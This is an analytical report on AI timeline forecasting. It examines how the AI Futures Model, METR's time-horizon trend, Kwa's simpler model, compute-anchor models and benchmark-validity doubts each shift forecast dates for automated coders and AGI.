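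In the following months progress was faster than either man expected. METR's revised test suite showed a steeper trend than the old one, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all kept up with the faster pace. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had cut his doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median also moved earlier, because he had shortened his doubling time and, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered his required horizon. Nearly all of his change came from the shorter doubling time, which moves the date by about a year in the table's d = 0.92 columns, while the lower horizon moves it by only two or three months.

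### Do the doublings get easier?

The growth factor matters more than anything else in step 3, but there is hardly any data on it. The longest argument about it began in June 2025, when titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. That model, the predecessor of the AI Futures Model, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. It gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon was 10% easier than the last (d = 0.9).

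titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next take 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on, and however many you add, the total never exceeds 45 months. The starting horizon drops out altogether. You could begin with an AI that manages a nanosecond of work and demand one that manages a trillion years, and the answer would still be under four years. Somebody tried this on the full simulation with 15 nanoseconds in place of 15 minutes, and the most likely date stayed in the middle of 2026.

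The forecasters accept the mathematics but say that titotal changed one input where he should have changed two. In their model, doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is much further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time. This seems a fair answer, but its drawback is that the two inputs can no longer be set separately, and the link between them depends on the curve in dispute.

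Their main argument for the curve is that an AI better than human programmers at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A horizon that goes from minutes to infinity while effective compute stays finite must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made a similar point when they introduced time horizons. titotal replied that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing work that would take a person forever, and that a very long but finite horizon doesn't require the same curve.

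Much of this dispute is about what "horizon" means. If a task's length is the time people need to finish it, an AI that can do whatever people can do, quickly and reliably enough, has an unlimited horizon. If length instead means difficulty itself, such as the number of steps in a task, some tasks will always be too hard for the AI, so its horizon stays finite. The case for the first meaning is that METR measures horizons by timing people.

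Even then, the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, and its success rate could fall as tasks get longer. In the paper's thought experiment, human programmers work 100 times as fast as normal. If a programmer at ordinary speed has a 2% chance of finishing some job in the time allowed, the fast one can make 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. That would meet the 80% requirement if the attempts are independent and the programmer can tell which one worked. Both conditions seem easier to meet on a short, well-specified job than on a project lasting years.

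None of this settles when the curve bends. Horizons could grow exponentially for another decade and shoot upwards only when AI is close to surpassing people at everything, in which case d = 1 would be the right value for dating the Automated Coder. The forecasters guess that the change will be less abrupt and the bend will show earlier. Their second argument for this is about skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take more planning, dividing up of work and noticing of mistakes. Every long project uses those same skills repeatedly, so an AI that improves at them improves at all long projects at once.

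titotal thinks the argument may run the other way for language models. There are many more examples and tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can do a week's programming by following instructions and copying code, but a year-long project needs someone with experience, and a system that learns from examples should find that gap wider than a person would. Neither side has measured this. Lifland tried to estimate how the difficulty of doublings changes with length before looking at what his answers implied for the curve, and he concluded that the formula probably makes short horizons speed up too early. He expected the real bend somewhere between weeks and months. He tried other formulas, found none that was better and comparably simple, and moved the factor from 0.9 to 0.92.

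Past data don't show which side is right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 points about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible explanation for the points it missed. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to about ten years away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and agree that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for their curve. Kokotajlo noted that other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. The authors still think they should have given the curve more than 45%, but only because of the two arguments above.

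Better data may not arrive in time to help. Longer tasks are much more expensive to build, and so is timing people as they do them. In December, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost entirely stopped measuring time horizons by 2027. Nobody could then tell whether the growth rate of horizons was increasing or still steady.

### Mistakes in the model itself

Titotal's objections about errors in the *AI 2027* model changed its forecast date more than his philosophical ones did. He ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its speed without AI. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated AI's speedup of research between the present and the superhuman coder. Halfway there, AI was making research 3.06x as fast, when Lifland had meant it to be 1.87x. Correcting this alone made the forecast for the superhuman coder nine months later.

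The nine months are part of a larger shift. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after revisions that addressed everything titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out and made a few other improvements. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

That median came from the simpler of two models in the *AI 2027* forecast, which extrapolated time horizons. The other began by estimating when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. titotal showed that the forecasters' curve for RE-Bench assumed a maximum score well above the best human's, and that with a maximum slightly below the best human's, the curve would never reach mastery. He also found that the simulation didn't use the curve, but used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. The forecasters defended the use of judgement,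 admitted that they should have explained it more clearly, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also apologized for a graph. People compared each new AI release with its rising line, but that line was an illustration the model had not produced, and it had a bug of its own. The forecasters added, correctly, that the line was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so new results would have looked like stronger support for their forecast if they had plotted the central path instead.

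titotal's broadest complaint was that nobody should make life decisions on a model with so little behind it. The reply was that people have to decide things like whether to go to law school anyway, and that a rough model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That defends the use of models in general. It doesn't make this one's median reliable, and the authors say as much when they describe adding their own adjustments.

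The replacement, the AI Futures Model, moved the date much further. With median settings, the faster-than-exponential version of the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model forecasts one in December 2031.

| Change between the models | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
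| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

The second row covers two problems with the old model. It left out diminishing returns to research, so if AI permanently doubled researchers' speed, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, and the bug that titotal found explains about half of that overestimate.

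Time horizons account for only one of the five years. This limits what any sensitivity table can show, because moving the sliders tests the inputs but not the equations. Adjusting d could not have revealed the missing diminishing returns, and the builders say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did during 2025. The April update, however, rested mainly on new evidence and moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

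### METR's model with eight parameters

Kwa wrote his version partly because he thought time horizons too poorly defined to support a parameter as powerful as the growth factor. The model in his note has no time horizons, no separate research taste and no Automated Coder. It dates the point at which AI does more than 99% of the work of AI research, and it consists of two equations. The first describes how fast software improves:

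S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the labour on each of those is L / (1 − f). At 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% a hundred times as much. The exponent α is well below 1, which reflects the diminishing returns to adding labour. If α is 0.2, a hundred times the labour multiplies research output by only about 2.5. C is compute, and ζ measures how much adding compute directly helps research.

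The last term represents diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by S shows that the percentage growth of software efficiency is research output divided by S^β. To keep the same percentage growth each time software efficiency doubles, research output must double if β is 1, but rise by only 23% if β is 0.3.

The second equation turns capability into automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

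C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a share between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and v sets how steep the curve is. Going from 50% automation to 73% takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of e^(1/v), so when 1/v is high, even a small gain in automation takes a large increase in effective compute.

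METR gives these ranges for January 2026, which Kwa calls educated guesses taken from other models and from asking around:

- Software efficiency was improving 5x a year.
- AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.
- 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2, and β between 0.3 and 1.
- Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year.

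Simulations that draw at random from the ranges give a median date in 2032. Three of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. The model leaves out time horizons, so it has no faster-than-exponential horizon growth. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and automated tasks can't substitute for the ones people still do. Another assumption, that labour and compute can replace each other more freely than in the AI Futures Model, makes the date earlier. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited compute with a fixed staff would still produce limited progress.

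A high β and a high 1/v delay the median most. A β of 0.9 gives a median of 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, a value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 37 times the effective compute. Kwa concludes that a median after 2036 needs both, so in this report's terms the two beliefs are decisive only together. The share of research output that comes from labour makes little difference, because both labour (through automation) and compute are growing quickly and progress continues whichever matters more.

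Steepness matters so much because going from 50% automation to 99% takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of e^(4.6/v). That factor is about 1,000 with 1/v at 1.5 and about 240 million with 1/v at 4.2. At the start of 2026 effective compute was growing about 13x a year (2.6 times 5), and at that pace the two increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. Starting from 25% automation instead of 50% adds eight months in the first case and 22 in the second. This calculation leaves out the speed-up from automation and the slowdown in compute after 2029, which have opposite effects, but it gives the same ranking as the simulation. As in Kokotajlo's uplift formula, AI's current level matters less than how quickly extra capability becomes extra automation.

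One of the builders of the AI Futures Model welcomed Kwa's simpler approach but thought it implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his simulations. His eight parameters can't represent a missing idea or a curve that flattens at 90%, so the simulations leave out most of the ways the date could be very late. Yet he also claims that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. For Kwa, a wall includes slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 together with a failure to find anything new worth scaling up, which is roughly what many people with long timelines expect.

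The two also disagreed about whether uplift can rule out the late dates that the growth factor allows. Kwa took the AI Futures team's estimate that coding uplift was 1.6x at the start of 2026, which in his model means AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If the share a year earlier was 20% at most, the automation curve is already steep, and he calculated that even with exponential horizons the date should come before about 2045 rather than in 2049. The team later corrected the 1.6x to 1.8x, which makes the curve steeper. The builder objected that there is very little evidence about present uplift or its trend, including whether the automation curve is logistic. Kwa also couldn't check the model against the past, because AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

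### Where the four beliefs are hidden

In both models, the beliefs about the bitter lesson, prediction as understanding, trend continuation and benchmark validity affect the forecast date through the equations or through inputs with other names.

The assumption that current trends will continue affects several inputs. In the AI Futures Model, it affects the growth factor, the present doubling time and the projections of compute and staff. In Kwa's model, it affects the compute and staff projections and β. A forecaster can believe in one part of the trend and doubt another. Someone who expects compute to slow but doublings to get easier would change two inputs that move the date in opposite directions, so the date might hardly change.

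How far doubts about benchmark validity move the date depends on which input they change. If real work is harder than METR's tasks, an AI needs a longer horizon on the test before a company can do without its programmers. Lifland's required horizon in the older model was high, at ten years, partly to allow for this. Under faster-than-exponential growth, even a very large allowance of this kind delays the date by less than a year. But if Naam is right that scores are pulling away from real ability, the same scepticism should lengthen the doubling time instead, which can delay the date by many years.

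The strong version of the bitter lesson, that no new ideas are needed, is built into the structure of the models. In both, more effective compute always means more automation. The AI Futures Model goes further by setting the ceiling of its automation curve at 105% of coding tasks, which guarantees that the curve passes 100% at some finite level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. If the ceiling were 95% because the last tasks needed an idea that nobody has had, the model would never predict an Automated Coder, however much compute a developer used. The model's structure also implicitly assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

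Neither model has an input for whether prediction amounts to understanding. A forecaster who thinks that language models only imitate understanding can represent this as slower doubling, a flatter automation curve or a ceiling below 100%, and these three choices lead to very different dates.

Forecasters adjust the model's result to account for what its equations leave out. In December Kokotajlo added a year to the model's date of 2029. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for undiscovered flaws in the model and the chance that training data would be a bottleneck. The same adjustment moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

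## Dropping the belief that computing power keeps growing

In the AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler model, the growth rate of compute is one of many inputs the forecaster sets. It is the central input in an older family of models, whose builders estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI and then when a developer will be able to afford it.

To test the belief that computing power will keep growing on trend, a forecaster can drop the strong version of it and assume that growth slows to half its pace, or stops, after a given year.

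### Dating AGI by the size of the training run

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in 1988 and forecast human-level machines for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000, and both arrived at dates in the late 2020s.

Cotra wrote the best-known version, a 2020 report on "biological anchors", for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train an AGI by comparing the training to processes in nature. One was a human upbringing, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds. Another was evolution, and repeating the computation done in animals' nervous systems on the way to humans would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra spread her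 probability over these two estimates and several in between, mostly for training an artificial network about as large as the brain, and her median year was 2050.

The choice of anchor affects the date most, because the largest anchor is seventeen powers of ten above the smallest. The faster effective compute grows, the fewer years each power of ten takes. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every two years after 2025, the amount of computation a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years, and software efficiency to double every two to three years. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 2.5x a year, compared with the 13x that Kwa's figures imply for January 2026.

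The table below starts from GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2022. It gives the year in which effective compute reaches each of three possible requirements, measured in FLOP with 2022 software.

| Requirement | 2.5x a year | 5x a year | 13x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2041 | 2033 | 2029 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2049 | 2037 | 2032 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 2057 | 2042 | 2034 |

Making the compute requirement a thousand times larger delays the date it is met by seven and a half years at the slowest growth rate in the table and by less than three years at the fastest. So the faster effective compute grows, the less it matters that nobody knows the requirement. The table is crude because it assumes each growth rate stays constant for decades.

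Tom Davidson used the middle row in his 2023 takeoff model, also for Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that an AGI would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 software. He also guessed that AI could do 20% of economically relevant tasks with a ten-thousandth of that, and in his model partial automation speeds up further research. The AGI requirement has the most influence on when AGI arrives, while the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks mostly determines how quickly AI gets from one to the other.

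With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040. Compute and software then grew faster than he had expected, and with the newer figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast moved about ten years earlier with no change in the assumptions about what AGI requires. Cotra's own median moved to about 2040 in 2022, but largely because she had come to think that a less demanding kind of training might be enough, which lowers the requirement.

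GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, sets its requirement by the same brain-based method and gives 2034 with its median parameters. Unlike the other two, it calculates how much an economy would choose to invest, given what automation would earn and how much it costs to build quickly, whereas Cotra assumed a path for spending. GATE's compute growth is therefore a result of the model. To use GATE to test the belief that computing power keeps growing, you would raise the cost of building quickly or lower the expected return and see how much investment slows.

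Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to stress-test compute-based models as thoroughly as they would climate or macroeconomic models, because these forecasts increasingly shape expectations and investment. They also count compute trends among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value. There is much less evidence for estimates of how much compute AGI requires, since nobody has trained one and measured it.

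### From compute growth to horizon growth

A slowdown in compute growth would matter less if software kept improving at the same pace. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI, so a forecaster might think that compute growth could stall without much effect on when AGI arrives.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that software would slow down too. They begin from two facts about 2019 to 2025. Time horizons grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months, and so did the total compute that developers used for training and experiments. The rest of the argument goes like this:

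1. A model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. If effective compute rises by 1%, the horizon rises by some percentage, e.
2. Better software comes from experiments, and experiments need compute. Each further gain is harder to find, as in Kwa's model, so software efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. Over time, its growth rate settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute.
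3. Developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so both grow as fast as the total.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates, so e must have been constant too. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

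Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same software gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. Earlier work on OpenAI estimated r at about 0.95. The multiplier, e × (1 + r), is then about 0.9, which fits the observation that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate.

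The argument's weak point is that two quantities growing steadily over the same years will always look proportional. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6x a year. The argument relies on step 2 to treat compute as the cause, and the paper calls that assumption contestable.

Whitfill and colleagues could test step 1. If e is constant, models that share the same software but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of the horizon is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are families of open models that each come in several sizes with nearly identical training methods. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points.

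Compute explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. Performance rose somewhat less steeply with compute for the biggest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same body of text, which left the biggest with too little data for their size. After a correction for this, compute explained 95%.

A straight line over about four powers of ten in compute is decent support for step 1. The paper doesn't present it as decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. It also can't support step 2, because every model within a family uses the same software, so the test can't show where better software comes from.

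The same calculation gives software progress of about 3.5x a year, close to an earlier estimate by Epoch. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What happens when OpenAI's spending slows

To see what a slowdown would do, Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own forecast of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows sharply.

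In this scenario, an AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative, and their website lets anyone enter a different compute path.

The delays get longer if the flattening among the biggest models is real. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, and a one-week horizon at 50% comes seven years late instead of two. If doublings instead get easier, as Kokotajlo and Lifland believe, the main results are too pessimistic. So the growth factor with the most influence on the AI Futures Model's forecasts also affects how long a compute slowdown delays progress.

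Horizons have grown much faster since Whitfill and colleagues wrote. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the METR update by Kinniment and colleagues, according to which the best models can do tasks that take people about a work week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If these figures are roughly right, a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate is two doublings away and will arrive in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

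The new pace is a problem for the proportionality argument itself as well as for the dates it predicts. If horizons now double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, proportionality implies that a developer whose compute used to grow 4x a year is now increasing it nearly 15x a year. None of the usual explanations of the speed-up involves compute growing that fast.

One explanation is the temporary boost from reinforcement learning that Kokotajlo described in December 2025. Compute for reinforcement learning grew faster than total compute, which invalidates step 3 of the derivation but not the other steps. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the boost would fade in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't faded by November 2026, since the doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to 10x a year.

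The other explanation is that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mother Jones, METR attributed the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic mostly to help from AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Tenobrus was speaking in a personal capacity, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

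If the speed-up came from moving compute around, it will end, and horizon growth will slow even if total compute keeps growing as it has. If it came from AI labour, software progress is becoming less dependent on compute, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow horizon growth by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

Their equation for software has compute as its only input, so it rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", a loop in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra hardware. They say their model holds only until such a loop begins, if one does.

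An appendix adds human researchers as a second input, with a weight of about two thirds against one third for experimental compute. With staff still growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small despite the large weight on labour because training compute still raises the horizon directly and staff grow slowly compared with compute.

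Labour would matter more if it grew much faster. With the same weights, if compute grew 4x a year and AI made the effective research workforce grow 10x a year, halving the growth of compute would cut horizon growth by only a little over a quarter.

### Months for near milestones, years for distant ones

If the time horizon is 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in July 2028. That 50-fold growth takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50), or about 20 months.

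If compute growth halves from January 2028 and horizon growth halves with it, the first 3.7 doublings of the horizon still take 13.4 months, but the remaining 1.9 take 7.2 months each. The one-year horizon then arrives after 27 months, in February 2029, seven months later than without the slowdown.

| Horizon | Growth continues | Growth halves from January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | July 2027 | July 2027 | None |
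| 1 year | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| 3 years | January 2029 | February 2030 | 13 months |
| 10 years | July 2029 | February 2031 | 19 months |
| 125 years | September 2030 | May 2033 | 32 months |

If the growth rate halves, each later milestone takes twice as long to reach, counting from the start of the slowdown. The delay therefore equals the time between the start of the slowdown and the date the milestone would otherwise have arrived. If growth falls to a third, the delay is twice that interval, and if it falls to a quarter, three times.

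The same arithmetic explains the longer delays at 80% reliability. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is a quarter as long, it is two doublings behind. At full speed, it reaches any given length seven months after the 50% horizon does. After the slowdown, the gap is more than fourteen months, because both doublings fall in the slow period.

The shortcut works for any horizon curve, exponential or not, as long as capability depends on effective compute and growth in effective compute slows in proportion. A slowdown then only makes the same progress take longer, so the shortcut applies directly to published forecasts. The last column below gives the share of the earlier growth rate that must remain after January 2028 for the median to fall no later than 2036.

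| Forecast | Median | Growth halves from January 2028 | Class | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | November 2027 | November 2027 | Minor | None |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2030 | Minor | 11% |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | January 2030 | January 2032 | Substantial | 22% |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2037 | Decisive | 53% |

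Kokotajlo's median doesn't depend on compute after 2027. The Metaculus forecasters' timeline counts as short only if growth continues, since losing about half of the growth would move their date out of the short range.

The table overstates the delays in two ways. First, the AI Futures Project's forecasters already expect compute to grow more slowly in later years, so the halving comes on top of that slowdown. A test of only the ordinary expectation of slower growth would leave their dates unchanged. Second, the table assumes that AI labour cannot make up for missing compute.

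A slowdown also affects the late end of a forecast far more than its middle. Lifland's 90% point would move from October 2070 to 2113. The slowdown makes the forecast more sensitive to how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Raising the required horizon from three years to 125 years delays the forecast date by 20 months without a slowdown and by 39 months with one.

### Chips, power and money to 2030

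The most detailed estimate of how far training can scale is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest limit, because such a run would need several gigawatts, about as much as a few large nuclear reactors produce. Chip production would have allowed a run a few times larger, limited mainly by the capacity of the factories that package chips and make their memory.

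Training compute would have to grow a little over 3x a year to get from GPT-4 in 2022 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Sevilla and Roldán, also at Epoch, measured growth of 4x to 5x a year up to 2024, so growth slows somewhat even on the optimistic reading of the physical limits. Kwa's forecast uses a still lower rate of 2.6x a year, yet its median is 2032, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the strong version of the belief.

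*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, 2025), a later article from Epoch, gives another reason to expect a slowdown. A company can rent a modest cluster within weeks, but a site that draws gigawatts needs land, grid connections and turbines years ahead. Investors then have to commit to the next round of building before they know what the last one will earn. The slowdown depends on investors' confidence as well as physical constraints, so it could ease after a run of impressive models or worsen after one disappointing generation.

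Finance may be the hardest limit to get around. If a dollar buys 1.4x as much compute each year, growing compute 4x a year takes 2.9x as much money every year. A developer that spends $20 billion on compute in 2026 would then need $1.3 trillion in 2030. If its compute grew 2.6x a year instead, it would need about $240 billion in 2030. A very rich company might conceivably cover the smaller amount from revenue and borrowing, but the larger one is more than most countries' annual output.

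Such sums are less absurd than they look because AI revenue has been growing quickly. In late 2025 the frontier AI companies had combined annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing around 4.1x a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Revenue growth therefore has to slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. But a forecaster who relies on that possibility to justify the compute needed to reach AGI is assuming the conclusion.

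Sarma and colleagues read capital investment as a set of informed bets by people with something to lose. Those bets are fair evidence that growth in computing power is not close to a limit, but weak evidence about 2030, because most of the money at stake so far pays for the next two or three years. OpenAI's projection is more direct evidence. The company has every reason to be ambitious, yet it expected its own compute growth to slow after 2028. It made that projection in 2025, though, and could revise it in either direction.

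If software efficiency improves 3.5x a year from 2022, Epoch's limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a run in 2030 is equivalent to about 4.5 × 10³³ FLOP with 2022 software, which is short of Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ by a factor of about 220. If compute then stopped growing, software alone would have to close the gap. At 3.5x a year, that would take a little over four years, until about 2034. If software progress fell to half its rate because experiments no longer got bigger, it would take until 2038 or 2039. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, it would take longer still, because software progress would keep slowing for as long as compute stood still.

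## Dropping the belief that benchmarks measure real ability

A developer could keep buying chips on schedule and still find that its models do much worse on its own projects than on benchmarks. The resulting delay to the forecast AGI date would depend on whether the gap between benchmark scores and real ability stays the same size or grows.

### Fixed gaps and growing gaps

Suppose a model's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. It then needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings to reach any given length on real work. At 3.6 months each, the latest doubling time from METR, they take 12 months. If benchmarks overstate horizons by a factor of k and horizons double every D months, then

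delay = D × log₂ k

| Overstatement | Extra doublings | Delay if D = 3.6 | Delay if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3x | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10x | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33x | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100x | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

Redwood Research estimates that time horizons are two or three times shorter on random tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite. At the current pace of horizon growth, correcting for this would therefore delay AGI forecasts by at most half a year, and correcting for even a hundredfold overstatement would delay them by only two years.

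The delay can also be zero if the forecaster has already allowed for the gap, as Lifland did with the required horizon in his older model. Adding a delay from the table would then count the same doubt twice.

When the gap grows, real horizons double more slowly than measured ones, and the delay depends on how many doublings remain. If real horizons equalled METR's 40 hours in November 2026 but doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a one-year horizon would take 41 months instead of 20. If real horizons also started at a tenth of the measured length, it would take 65 months, until April 2032. The slower doubling alone adds 20 months and the tenfold gap alone adds 12, but together they add 44.

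One comparison between a benchmark and real work can reveal a gap, but finding out whether the gap is growing requires measuring real work at least twice in the same way.

### METR's longer tasks

METR had to extend its test because the best models were failing too few of the tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even the recently enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, has carried a warning since May that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

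To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task under the same instructions as the AI. It averages the times of those who succeed, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

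For the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on much longer tasks and on more open-ended ones. The work-week horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from these tests, which used estimated human completion times for most of the new tasks.

If the estimates are wrong by the same factor at every task length, the horizons shift but the doubling time stays the same, whereas an error factor that grows with length changes the doubling time. Suppose the estimators get hour-long tasks right but judge that 20-hour tasks take 40 hours. A measured rise from one hour to 40 is then a real rise to only 20. That is 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3 over the same 19 months, so each takes 4.4 months instead of 3.6.

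METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar", so a model must be able to clear the bar without producing useful designs.

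A model that can finish a week of programming but can't design one useful evaluation has a large gap between its measured time horizon and its research ability. But models' judgement has improved within a year, so the gap isn't obviously growing. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from models passing a single threshold once, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

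There is good reason to think the gap might grow. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If companies keep putting more compute into reinforcement learning, models could improve faster on checkable tasks than on others.

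METR's earlier work in other fields suggests a fixed gap, because it found similar exponential trends with different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the hardest kind of work has a horizon a thousand times shorter than coding, it is ten doublings behind, or three years at the current pace. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to do nearly all remote jobs has to allow for those three years, while one predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive can mostly ignore them.

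### How solid is the doubling time?

Outsiders who have reanalysed METR's data find its doubling time more reliable than its horizons. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in these lengths by allowing for failed attempts, tasks that few people tried and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

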